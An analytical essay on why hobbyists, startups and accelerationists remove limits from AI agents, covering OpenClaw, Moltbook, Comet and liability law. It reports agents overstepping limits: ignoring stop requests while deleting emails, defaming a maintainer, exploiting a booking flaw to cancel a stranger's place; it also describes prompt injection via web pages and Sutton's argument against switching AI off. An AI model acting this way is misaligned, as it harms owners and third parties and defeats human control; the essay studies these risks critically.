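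An agent like this is useful only if it can access its owner's accounts. Users let OpenClaw read their messages, send emails and run commands. They also add plug-ins called "skills", and the agent decides when to use them and how to combine them. Ben Seri, a security executive, told Goldman (2026) in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents*, "The only rule is that it has no rules." In the same article, Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, warned that owners can grant more authority than they realise, and that a small mistake in the permissions can grow quickly when the agent combines several skills. Outsiders can also exploit those permissions by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent will read.

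Some owners asked for limits and found that they didn't hold. Summer Yue told her agent to suggest which emails to delete and to do nothing until she agreed. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software had to condense the conversation to fit the model's memory, and the condensed version left out her instruction. According to an account that Willison reproduces, the agent started deleting emails and carried on after she messaged it several times to stop, so she had to run to her Mac Mini to end it. Yue's approval step was only an instruction in the chat. A program that blocked deletions until she pressed a button would have kept working after the conversation was condensed.

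Moltbook, a social network where only AI agents were supposed to post, appeared during the same weeks. Admirers saw agents organising themselves and discussing how to talk privately. Willison thought most of the content was slop from models replaying the science fiction in their training data, but he also took the agents as evidence that people really want this kind of assistant.

*Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, reports that the founder built the platform with AI, by his own account without writing any code, and left its database open to anyone. The database held 1.5 million access tokens for agents' accounts, 35,000 email addresses, and private messages, some of which contained passwords for other companies' services. Anyone could also edit posts that thousands of agents would read, and so feed instructions to other people's agents. The site's team fixed the vulnerabilities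 a little over three hours after Wiz contacted them.

The database also gave a better idea of how many hobbyists were involved. Moltbook advertised 1.5 million agents, but they belonged to about 17,000 people, an average of 88 each, so the advertised number greatly overstates how many people were building agents. The site also had no way to tell an agent from a person running a script. GitHub stars and installation counts can overstate the number of builders too, since many people who bookmark or install a program never use it.

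### When the harm reaches other people

A badly supervised agent often harms its owner first, and sometimes other people too. Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw while he was snowed in and used it to send himself a daily news digest. After he gave it access to his text messages, it sent more than 500 messages to him and his wife and spammed other contacts, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026).

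A more serious case began on February 11, 2026. An OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun had offered a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, turned it down. A news report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1373* attributes the rejection to a rule that contributions must come from people. The agent looked into Shambaugh's background and published a 1,100-word post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

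It took some time to establish who was responsible. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh (2026) plotted the agent's GitHub activity with help from a volunteer, Robert Lehmann. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and had published the post eight hours in. Shambaugh considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern shows that no human was typing each command, but an owner could still have sent a single instruction to attack. Willison notes that prompting an agent to do this is trivial.

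The owner came forward in mid-February, still anonymous. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports his claim that he neither ordered the post nor read it before it appeared. He called the project a social experiment, meant to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent had a file describing its personality, which called it a programming god and told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down. Shambaugh found none of the usual tricks for getting around a model's refusals in the file. (The file also invited the agent to rewrite it, so the owner may not have written every line.)

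Shambaugh believes the owner's claim, though it is convenient for the owner and nobody can check it. Even if it is true, the owner had told the agent to blog frequently without review, and he left it running for six days after the post went up. If the post began as an honest mistake, leaving the agent running that long showed indifference. The AI Incident Database still lists the agent's deployer as unknown.

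In August an Australian man asked his OpenClaw agent to book a sold-out fitness class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the agent found a security flaw and used it to reserve places for him months further ahead than the booking software was meant to allow. He then asked for a higher position on a waiting list, and the agent discovered that any user could cancel anyone else's place. It tried this on the person at the top of the list, removing them, and told its owner that he had moved from fourth to third. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cyber security agency, says that the user had not explicitly approved the cancellation and that the agent could not undo it. ASD (2026) calls this specification gaming, achieving the stated goal by a route the user didn't intend.

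The agent was running on Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model with its maker's safeguards in place. So an agent can harm a stranger even if its owner hasn't removed the model's refusals. Broad access, a vague request and a website that didn't check who was cancelling a booking were enough. The website's operator shares the blame, but a human customer would probably never have found the flaw, and most who did would have left the other person's booking alone.

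### Why they take the limits off

Curiosity gets many people started. A writer for Scientific American's *OpenClaw* set up an assistant without a pressing need for one, then asked a friend what to do with it. The table shows other motives and the different limits they relate to.

| Motive | Limit that tends to go | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | Human approval, because the owner wants to see what the agent does alone | The owner of MJ Rathbun |
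| Convenience | Human approval and limits on access | Boyd's access to text messages |
| Reputation | Whatever delays a release | Moltbook, built quickly with AI and opened to the public without basic security |
| Provocation | Any limit whose removal will draw attention | ChaosGPT |
| Small profit | Human approval, and later dependence on one platform | An agent that publishes blog posts for money |

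Convenience probably accounts for more missing limits than any other reason on the list. Nobody seems to have surveyed hobbyists about this, so the evidence comes from what users do. Anthropic reports that users of its coding tool, Claude Code, approve 97% of permission prompts, which suggests that most prompts interrupt people unnecessarily, and it says that reviewing them can become a habit. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of their sessions, and more often as they gained experience. These users are mostly programmers at work. A hobbyist whose agent has access to the family's messages may be more careful, though the stories above suggest otherwise.

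The owner of MJ Rathbun described the same impatience. When the agent told him about a comment on its work, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me", according to Longterm Wiki's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a partial copy of Shambaugh's later post. He had the agent keep a blog so he could read about what it was doing instead of getting messages from it. The blog gave him a record of the agent's actions but no chance to stop them beforehand.

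Reputation is a stronger incentive than it may appear. Steinberger got a job at OpenAI less than three months after the first version of OpenClaw. Other developers can see that releasing a popular agent quickly may help their careers more than releasing a careful one late. OpenClaw does publish security advice and warn its users about the risks, so this is not a criticism of Steinberger.

### Could a hobbyist's agent support itself?

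Small profits matter because an agent that pays its own bills can outlast its owner's interest in it. The levels of independence that Qu and colleagues describe, from an agent whose owner pays for everything to one that earns, copies itself and adapts, rest on four properties:

- Operational independence: the agent does its work without a human watching in real time.
- Resource autonomy: it can earn, hold and spend enough to keep running without a fixed sponsor.
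- Persistence: it can move or restart elsewhere, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- Adaptive capability: it can change its methods or tools when conditions change.

Each level adds a property. Most OpenClaw agents have only the first property, and some have only part of it. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't give an agent the second unless the agent also earns enough to cover its costs.

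On the paper's figures, which come from two different systems, an agent that runs continuously would clear about $32 a week before other costs. Small changes are enough to turn that profit into a loss:

| Invented week | Revenue | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs all week, 168 hours | $200 | $168 | $32 profit |
| The same, but each post earns a fifth less | $160 | $168 | $8 loss |
| The same as the first row, plus one software fault | $200 | $268 | $68 loss |
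| Writes the same posts in 40 hours, then stops | $200 | $40 | $160 profit |

The agent that earned $200 in a week had published about 2,000 posts, so each post earned 10 cents. Running the agent continuously would cost 8.4 cents a post, which leaves little room for advertising income to fall.

The software fault in the table comes from a user's post in the forum thread *Clawdbot Personal Assistant > Moltbot > OpenClaw*. An error about a missing tool sent the user's agent into a loop that used 50 million tokens before the user stopped it. At Kimi K3.1 Pro's price of $2 per million input tokens, that would cost $100, or three weeks' profit. The user's limit was 250,000 tokens every three seconds, so the loop could have used all 50 million in ten minutes. An agent with no human sponsor would need enough savings to cover accidents like this, or a spending limit that cuts it off.

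The last row supports a point that Qu and colleagues make against sceptics. An agent can stick to one profitable job and stay idle when there is nothing to earn, if it pays only for the hours it uses.

The success rate on paid work matters even more. The Remote Labor Index measures how often an agent's freelance work is at least as good as a human professional's. Suppose a job pays $100 and each attempt costs the agent $10, so it breaks even at a 10% success rate. It would lose an average of $7.50 per attempt at the 2.5% rate cited in the April paper, but make an average profit of $31.30 at the 41.3% rate reported in November.

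A real business would be harder. A freelancer who fails more than half the time collects bad reviews, and an agent also has to open accounts and get paid. Qu and colleagues also point to errors that build up over long jobs, and to agents that make themselves worse when they try to improve. Most existing agents with their own wallets rely on a single source of income, usually issuing joke cryptocurrencies, and a change in one platform's rules can wipe out that income. Truth Terminal, one of the best known, is a chatbot with a social media account. Its income depended at least partly on people finding it entertaining, and few copies would be likely to get the same attention.

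For now, a hobbyist's agent is more likely to cost its owner money than to make them rich. This limits how long such agents run, because an owner who gets bored stops paying. The limit will weaken as models get cheaper and better at paid work.

### What would hold hobbyists back

Few hobbyists face legal threats. Boyd spoke to a reporter under his own name, and most hobbyists probably aren't hiding either, but hardly anyone would sue over a burst of text messages or a place on a gym waiting list. In the case where the harm was worse, the owner stayed anonymous. The Decoder reports that he had also split the agent's work among models from several companies so that none of them could see all of it. Shambaugh wants rules that make agents identifiable and their operators liable. Those rules would help most with owners who can foresee trouble, but Yue, Boyd and the gym customer had no reason to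 think they were about to do anything wrong.

Default settings can reach far more people than prosecution can, because OpenClaw's developers could change the default for everyone who installs an update, while a prosecutor would have to find those people one at a time. In Anthropic's study, when asking for approval was the default, new users kept at least some approvals in about 80% of sessions. They loosened the limits later, so defaults protect beginners best. Users are more likely to keep a default that stops only risky actions than one that asks about everything.

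Developers can limit an agent's access without removing it all, though one objection is that nobody wants a safe version. Shambaugh quotes Dania Durnas, a writer at the company Aikido Security, who argues that an OpenClaw without its dangerous powers is just ChatGPT with extra steps. Shea-Blymyer sees the same tension, since more access makes an agent both more interesting and more dangerous. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy was wary of running OpenClaw but liked the look of NanoClaw, an alternative that Willison mentions. Its core is about 4,000 lines of code, short enough for one person to check, and by default it runs everything in containers, which are sealed-off parts of the computer. A container would protect the owner's files, but it wouldn't have saved the stranger's place at the gym, because the agent acted through an ordinary website. MJ Rathbun also ran on an isolated machine,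 which protected its owner's data but didn't protect Shambaugh.

Companies that host models and accounts can protect outsiders better. Most hobbyists rent their models, and their agents need accounts on GitHub, email services or booking sites to act. A provider that notices an agent attacking a website can cut it off without knowing its owner's name. An owner who switches between providers makes this harder, as the matplotlib case showed, and one who runs an open-weight model at home avoids the model provider altogether. The sites where the agent acts can still enforce their own rules. The gym's software, for example, only needed to check that whoever cancelled a booking had made it.

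Payment checks work in a narrower set of cases. An agent has no legal identity, so it can't easily open a bank account, and a freelance site that verifies its workers can exclude it unless a human lets it use their name. Qu and colleagues point out that some model services and cloud companies already accept cryptocurrency, which doesn't require a legal identity. Checks at these companies would mostly affect the few hobbyists who want an agent to cover its own running costs from what it earns. They would not stop someone from paying for a careless assistant with an ordinary credit card.

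Community norms have had mixed results. Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out, but the refusal set off the attack, and about a quarter of commenters on the dispute took the agent's side. After several days of public criticism, the owner came forward, apologised and published the personality file without a court order. Shambaugh asked him to shut the agent down, and its GitHub account later became inactive. Such norms work on people who care what other programmers think of them, which includes many hobbyists but probably not anyone who wants to provoke.

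### Hobbyists also find the flaws

Shea-Blymyer told Goldman it was good that OpenClaw had caught on with hobbyists first, because everybody could learn how such agents fail before large companies relied on them. Some cases support this view. Jameson O'Reilly, an independent researcher, found Moltbook's open database separately from Wiz. Lehmann's spreadsheet helped show how MJ Rathbun had behaved, and other owners learned from Yue's story that an instruction in a chat can disappear. A closed company might have kept these failures private.

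Fixes can arrive faster than a project can review them. The user whose agent used up 50 million tokens submitted a fix, and so did 92 other people, at a time when OpenClaw was receiving 30 to 60 proposed changes an hour. The fault was easy to find, but the project didn't have enough people to sort through the proposed fixes. Money from a foundation or a company could solve that problem.

The benefits also depend on the failures staying small. Shambaugh understood how these agents work, had already removed much of his personal information from the internet, and could spend hours writing a reply on the day the post appeared. He expects the next thousand targets to be less prepared. He also hadn't agreed to take part in the experiment. Hobbyists who test agents on their own inboxes, or on websites whose owners have given permission, can teach the same lessons without experimenting on strangers.

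## Startups competing on autonomy

A startup that sells AI agents usually has more money than a hobbyist and a stronger reason to remove limits, because customers may leave for a rival whose agent asks fewer questions. It is also the easiest kind of builder to sue. This group excludes the leading laboratories but includes some companies that are no longer small.

### What a startup gains by asking less

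Suppose an agent needs 12 minutes to prepare a set of invoices and asks for approval six times along the way. If the customer takes two minutes to notice and answer each request, the job takes 24 minutes. Without the approvals it takes 12, so the product is twice as fast. Now suppose a better model does the same work in 4 minutes. The approvals still take 12, and removing them makes the product four times as fast:

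gain in speed = 1 + (time spent waiting ÷ time spent working)

Each improvement in the model makes the remaining approvals seem more burdensome. They also use up the customer's attention. If each job needs six approvals and each approval takes 30 seconds, someone who gives the agent 20 jobs a day spends an hour on approvals.

Autonomy is also easy to sell. A two-minute video can show an agent booking a whole trip without interruption, but viewers won't see the mistake it would make on one trip in a thousand. Many buyers have too little experience with agents to judge their reliability for themselves. The AI Agent Index (Staufer et al.) cites a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of 1,993 companies were at least experimenting with agents.

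Some of the mistakes hurt people who never bought the product. The figures below are invented and cover 1,000 of the invoice jobs. They are based on the assumptions that the customer's time is worth $50 an hour and that approvals would have caught one mistake costing $4,000.

| Effect of removing approvals | Customer | Strangers | Everyone together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention saved (50 hours) | +$2,500 | $0 | +$2,500 |
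| The mistake | −$1,000 | −$3,000 | −$4,000 |
| Balance | +$1,500 | −$3,000 | −$1,500 |

The customer would pay up to $1.50 more per job for the agent without approvals, even though it makes people worse off overall. If the startup had to compensate the strangers the agent harms, it would need to charge another $3 per job, which is more than the customer would pay for the change.

### Why tools tend to become agents

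Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the best-known version of this economic argument. It answers a proposal by Holden Karnofsky, who hoped people could get most of the benefits of AI from tools. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which works out a good route and displays it, leaving the driver to decide. An agent would work out the route and then drive it.

Gwern doubts that tools can compete with autonomous agents. If a human overseer takes up half the time a trading program needs for each decision, better software can at most double its speed. A firm that removes the overseer escapes that limit. Customers also want results more than advice, since someone who asks for directions wants to reach the destination. The overseer may also stop being useful. When humans and chess programs played as teams, the humans' judgement helped at first, but as the programs improved,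 human errors, including misclicks, caused a growing share of the losses.

The second part of the argument is that autonomy can make a system more intelligent, because a system that chooses which data to examine or which experiment to run can learn more than one that waits for people to supply everything. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving advice, so it should never do worse than a tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when not to act, which Claude had not when it gave away discounts at the vending machine. Another objection is that today's models get much of their ability from predicting fixed collections of text, with the agent's skills added later. This weakens the claim about intelligence, but a customer in a hurry may still prefer the agent.

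Events since then mostly fit the prediction. According to a comment in *AGI isn't just a technology*, within weeks of getting access to OpenAI's model in June 2020, somebody had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. Startups such as Adept later formed to turn models into agents. ChatGPT and Perplexity began as products that answered questions, and later added the ability to act. However, the index only covers agents, so it can't show how many tools never became agents.

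Speed explains why a company would remove most approvals better than why it would remove all of them. In the invoice example, keeping only the approval before payment cuts the job from 24 minutes to 14. Staufer and colleagues found four browser agents that ask for approval only at risky steps, such as logging in or paying. A business with many jobs can also let the agent start the next one while the first waits for approval. So a company that removes even the last approval needs another reason, such as a simpler demonstration or customers who want to leave the agent running overnight.

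### Do customers insist on controls?

Gwern expects buyers to prefer agents unless the agents are considerably worse, and they often are. Even the best agent on the Remote Labor Index fails more than half its freelance projects, and the buyer has to find and fix the failures. A buyer who has to check all the work afterwards saves little by not approving actions along the way.

Large customers can demand controls before they sign. The index contains some evidence that they do, because companies document what business customers commonly ask for. Only five of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standard, such as SOC 2, an audit of how a company protects customers' data, while ten had no documented safety framework. HubSpot's Breeze has several compliance certifications and by default requires approval for actions when a customer sets up an agent. The security company PacketLabs has also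 tried to break into it, but HubSpot publishes neither the methods nor the results. These controls mainly protect the customer and do less for a stranger who receives a message from the customer's agent.

Insurers have a better reason to care about harm to strangers, because a liability policy pays strangers' claims. An insurer could charge more to cover an agent that makes payments unsupervised, or refuse to cover it. But it needs a record of past claims to set a sensible price, and most of these agents came out or gained their main abilities only in 2024 and 2025.

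Another reply to Gwern is that a bad failure can destroy a young company. That threat restrains a startup still looking for customers far less than a company with a business to protect, because many startups expect to fail anyway. For example, a hypothetical startup with a 20% chance of becoming worth $100 million and an 80% chance of becoming worthless is worth $20 million on average. If launching without approvals raises its chance of success to 35% but also brings a one-in-four chance of a scandal that closes it, the average rises to about $26 million. An established company worth $100 million would lose $25 million on average by accepting the same chance of closure.

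### What agent companies publish about safety

Buyers can find little public information about the safety of AI agents. For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of 30 agents as they stood at the end of that year, and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases.

| Public information | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Results on tests of ability | 9 |
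| Safety evaluation of the agent itself, as well as its model | 4 |
| Documented safety testing by a third party | 3 |
| No internal safety results | 25 |
| No documented guardrails | 9 |
| Documented way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |

The four agents with their own safety evaluations all come from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the three with documented outside testing all come from OpenAI and Anthropic. None come from a startup. A startup can point buyers to its supplier's tests of the underlying model, but those tests don't cover what happens after the startup adds tools, memory and access to accounts.

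The figure for stopping overstates how well agents can be stopped, because Staufer and colleagues read documentation and didn't test the controls. Some business platforms only let customers stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A customer with 40 agents might well hesitate to do that when only one misbehaves. The German company n8n, whose product lets businesses build agents that start work automatically, documented no way to stop them.

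Unpublished tests may exist. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, and only four of the 30 entries drew substantive comments. The index also favours widely used products and includes large companies such as Microsoft and IBM, so smaller startups may be better or worse than it suggests.

### Comet, Browser Use and Manus

Perplexity's browser, Comet, contains an agent that carries out tasks on websites. Once given a task, it proceeds without the approval steps that ChatGPT Agent has, and the user can't easily intervene until it finishes. In 2025 security researchers showed that a malicious page could covertly give Comet commands, and that a specially written link could extract data from services the user had connected. Perplexity has published research on defending against such attacks, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation or outside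 test of Comet.

Comet has also caused disputes with website owners. Many owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated visitors to keep away from certain pages. Perplexity says the file shouldn't apply to an agent fetching a page for a user, because the agent works "just like a human assistant". That argument is reasonable for a single shopper, but it isn't a reason for the agent to be hard to recognise. Amazon threatened legal action because Comet did not identify itself as an agent.

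ChatGPT Agent is the only agent in the index that adds a cryptographic signature to its requests, which lets websites identify it. At least six agents disguise their traffic to look like a person's browser. Leon Staufer says in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* that website operators can no longer tell a human visitor from a legitimate agent or a bot copying their content. A startup that labels its agent risks having websites block it while they let a disguised competitor through.

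Browser Use goes further in its advertising, marketing its agent as able to get past anti-bot systems. As with Comet, users can't step in during a task. Websites rely on anti-bot systems to keep out agents whose owners they can't identify, and Browser Use sells a way around them, though some of its customers surely have innocent reasons, such as getting through a badly designed form. The company also publishes its scaffold, so hobbyists and criminals can use it without becoming customers.

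The evidence about Manus, a general-purpose agent, is weaker. Staufer and colleagues found only one of the eight kinds of safety information for Manus, compared with all eight for Anthropic's Claude Code, and they list a known security incident or concern for Manus. This is good evidence of poor disclosure, but Manus may still have limits that its developer didn't document.

The documented problems with these three products are security holes, missing information and disputes over access to websites. The products are very different from the self-sovereign agents that Qu and colleagues describe, which a startup has little reason to build.

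### Easy to sue, harder to collect from

Most startups build on another company's model, and that company can refuse their riskier requests or close their accounts. Switching to an open-weight model removes the supplier's control.

Courts constrain these startups more than suppliers do. Companies incorporated in Delaware developed 13 of the 30 agents, and a plaintiff can look up where to serve them legal papers. Amazon knew whom to threaten with legal action over Comet, whereas the owner of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh is still anonymous. Investors add to the pressure, because a serious lawsuit can deter investors in the next funding round or a buyer for the company.

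However, a court can take only what the company has left, because shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, and a startup spends that money month by month. The funded company in the earlier deterrence example held back because it had $40 million to lose. Once it has spent all but $6 million, its break-even point rises to 83%, well above its 60% chance of getting caught, and the same company launches. Liability therefore deters a startup least when it is running out of cash and most needs something impressive to show investors. An assessor judging whether a startup can be deterred should ask how many months of money it has left.

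### Which laws reach a startup

The laws that California, New York and Illinois have passed on frontier AI, meaning the most powerful models, hardly affect startups competing on autonomy. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At the rental price used earlier for training costs, that much computation would cost about $175 million. The law then distinguishes developers by revenue:

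- A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it.
- A smaller frontier developer must still publish a basic report with each new frontier model, report critical safety incidents to the state, and refrain from punishing employees who warn of catastrophic risks.

California's act, as passed, sets fines of up to $1 million per violation of its publication and reporting rules, but only for larger developers. The duties on large developers in New York's RAISE Act also start at $500 million in revenue. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits for large frontier developers from 2028. A company that raised $300 million and trained a frontier model but had very little revenue would fall under California's lighter duties. A startup that puts a scaffold around Claude or Kimi isn't a frontier developer.

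For the same reason, such a startup would gain little if Congress blocked these laws. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the Great American AI Act, a draft federal bill with a three-year ban on state laws that specifically regulate AI model development.

The European Union's AI Act covers more companies, including foreign ones that sell in the EU. But most of its duties apply only to uses it classes as high-risk, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that many agents fall outside that class. The EU has also delayed the high-risk duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

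That leaves general liability law, which has no revenue threshold. A person harmed by an agent can sue the company for negligence, but must show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the loss. Product liability may not require proof of carelessness if the product was defective, though American courts have disagreed about when software counts as a product. A startup's terms of service can limit what its customers may claim, but they don't bind people who never agreed to them.

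Strangers harmed by an agent still face practical problems in proving who was at fault. One company may have made the model, another built the scaffold, and a third chosen the permissions, and each can blame the others. The startup also holds the logs and test results that would show what it did wrong. Legal scholars have concentrated on the biggest companies. For example, an essay in Lawfare on liability for frontier developers does not cover those who adapt models or supply tools for agents, leaving them for future work.

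Ramakrishnan, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation, suggests making negligence easier to prove when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong. Courts would use a rule similar to the "malfunction doctrine" in product liability, which lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed. If an agent broke into a stranger's account, for example, the stranger could take the case to a jury without first finding out which precaution the company had skipped.

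### What the SAFE AI Act would add

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US House of Representatives, would go further. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). This liability would cover harm that a startup's customers have no reason to pay to prevent. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

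The bill might not make the startup pay for harm its agent causes, though. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presents the bill as a set of federal safety requirements for frontier AI. If "developer" means whoever trained the model, a stranger harmed by a startup's agent would have a claim against OpenAI or Anthropic. Those companies would then have good reason to inspect what startups build on their models and to cut off the careless ones. A startup using a Chinese open-weight model would not face that pressure. The final text should therefore define who counts as the developer when one company trains a model and another turns it into an agent.

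Another proposal, the draft CLAIM Act from Representative Lori Trahan, may affect agent startups more directly. It would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers over harm their agents cause (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

Under a model bill on product liability from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for stricter AI rules, developers, distributors and the companies that deploy an AI model could all be liable, each in proportion to its contribution to the harm. The frontier developer would count as the manufacturer unless somebody else had altered the model "substantially and unforeseeably". A startup that removes the refusals from an open-weight model has arguably altered it substantially, but hardly unforeseeably, since people often do this. Both the startup and the original developer could therefore be sued.

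### Telling a mistake from a business model

A startup may sell an agent that acts without human approval because it misjudges the danger, or because the harm would fall on strangers. An assessor can't tell which from the product alone, but can look at what the founders knew and what they did next.

| Evidence | Suggests a misjudgement | Suggests profit from ignoring the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before launch | Few tests, or tests in easy conditions | Tests that found the problem, followed by an unchanged launch |
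| The company's own use | Staff run the agent with the same permissions as customers | Staff keep limits that customers don't get |
| Response to a report of harm | A quick fix and a warning to users | A fix only when a paying customer complains |
| Advertising | Overconfident claims about reliability | Evasion of other people's safeguards as a selling point |

By these standards, Browser Use has chosen to help agents get past websites' defences, regardless of what it believes about the harm. Perplexity is harder to classify. It has studied the attacks that affect Comet and published what it learned, which an indifferent company might not bother to do, but it has kept a design in which the user can't easily step in.

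Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. In the invented example, the startup would owe strangers $3,000 for every 1,000 jobs but earn at most $1,500 extra by skipping approvals. A startup that knew this would probably restore approval for the steps that can hurt outsiders. It might also try to move the agent into a subsidiary with almost no assets, so the rule works only if somebody checks that the company can pay.

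A startup that believes costly mistakes happen once in 10,000 jobs would see no reason to change at first, because it would expect to owe only $300 per 1,000 jobs. If the true rate is once in 1,000, it would have about 20 claims after 20,000 jobs instead of the two it expected, and would quickly learn that it had underestimated the risk.

Rare disasters give no such warning. If the harm were $3 million once in a million jobs, the average cost to strangers would be the same $3 per job, but the startup would probably complete half a million jobs without a claim. It might then be unable to pay the first one. The Future of Life Institute (2026) argues, in a second model bill, that strict liability gives frontier developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release. This argument is persuasive for a large laboratory that has the money to pay claims and the staff to estimate unlikely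 events. A startup with ten employees may need an outside test and compulsory insurance before launch, because it won't learn of the danger from its own experience in time.

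## Accelerationists and people who accept human replacement

Startups remove an agent's limits because customers pay for speed. Some people would remove them on principle, whether or not anyone paid. They may believe that AI should develop faster, distrust whoever would enforce the limits, or think that AI deserves to take humanity's place. Critics often treat them as one camp that wants everyone dead, but they hold at least four different positions:

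- Faster technological progress is good for people.
- Restrictions on AI concentrate power, and open release is safer.
- AI may rightly succeed humanity.
- Humanity should be destroyed.

Someone who hopes AI will cure cancer may be appalled by the idea that it should replace their children. The positions also differ in how much reason they give anyone to build an unrestricted agent.

### Faster progress is good for people

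Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a loose movement that began online in 2022 and wants technology, including AI, to develop as fast as possible. According to a comment in *What is up with e/acc*, a forum discussion, most e/acc followers are apolitical and expect new technology to give everyone longer, better lives. They see stopping AI much as other people would see stopping penicillin. They think a rogue AI is so unlikely that AI would save far more lives than a rogue AI could be expected to take.

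This argument is strong if the risk is tiny. Suppose advanced AI would save 5 million lives a year. With about 8 billion people alive, delaying it by a year saves more lives than it loses only if the delay lowers the chance of AI killing everyone by more than one in 1,600. People who care equally about human lives can therefore disagree about the delay because they estimate the risk differently. Someone who puts the whole risk at one in a million should oppose the delay, while someone who puts it at 10% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a hundredth of that risk should support it.

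Nothing here requires an unrestricted agent. A hospital that wants a new drug needs an agent that runs the right experiments and stops when told to. An accelerationist of this kind might remove approval steps that waste time, as many startups do, but gains nothing from an agent that nobody can switch off.

### Restrictions concentrate power

The founders of e/acc also care about who controls AI. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, one of them objects to giving control to "a few hall monitors". Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, makes a fuller argument in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, under the pen name Beff Jezos. He argues that no central authority can gather enough information to steer something as complex as a civilisation, that heavy regulation reduces the variety of things people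 try, and that corruption at the top of a hierarchy can spoil everything below it.

He supports the point about variety with a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher that relates how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. A market can work in a similar way. Suppose half the companies in an industry grow by 20% a year and the other half don't grow at all, so average growth is 10%. After a year the growing companies make up 54.5% of the industry, and average growth rises to 10.9%, even though no company is growing faster. If every company grew by 10%, the average would stay at 10%.

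This applies poorly to AI agents because selection favours whatever spreads, which may not be what helps people. Among agents that can copy themselves, the fastest copiers become the most common, even if they only send spam. Trial and error also depends on people being able to recover from the errors.

Distrust of central control naturally leads people to favor releasing AI models openly. If one company controls the best agents, it could abuse them, or a government could order it to. If many people have similar agents, they can inspect the agents, compete with the company and defend themselves. This argument is persuasive when defending is about as easy as attacking, but much less so when an attacker needs to find only one security hole and the defender has to fix them all.

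Publishing a model lets other people build an unrestricted agent, though it is different from launching one. An open-weight developer can still take precautions before release, as Moonshot did when it reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to exploit security flaws.

### AI may rightly succeed humanity

The best-known person to defend succession is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computer science's most prestigious prize, for work on reinforcement learning. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave an argument in four steps:

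1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that succession, either to AI or to humans enhanced by it, is inevitable. The fourth step of his argument is the weakest, since the most intelligent people in a country rarely run it. Even if all four steps are correct, they only predict succession; they don't show that people should help bring it about. If succession will happen anyway, a builder has no need to hurry it by releasing an agent.

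Sutton has separate reasons for welcoming human replacement. He describes a universe that went from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and is now producing designed intelligent things. He thinks people can choose to regard them as offspring and be proud. A reader commenting on Verdon's notes mocks a similar appeal to the "will of the universe" by imagining a doctor who refuses to treat a cancer patient because her body will nourish the ecosystem. The comment is crude, but it has a point, because what the universe tends to do doesn't settle what people should do.

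Sutton comes closest to defending unrestricted agents when he talks about control. According to Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, he asked the *Wall Street Journal* whether parents would want a button that turned off a child who misbehaved. Rifat's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that Sutton told a 2023 conference in Toronto that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves, and that some of them could set their own goals. He excluded others, such as self-driving cars.

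If an AI system has interests, switching it off may wrong it, but everyone else's interests matter too. An AI system also differs from a child, because parents can't make a thousand copies of a child overnight, and society has courts and police for adults who hurt others. Patel made a related objection, that someone who wants change should first ask what kind, since the Bolshevik Revolution was change too. Sutton replied that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people. By that standard, a builder who releases an agent nobody can stop does wrong, because billions of people never agreed to it.

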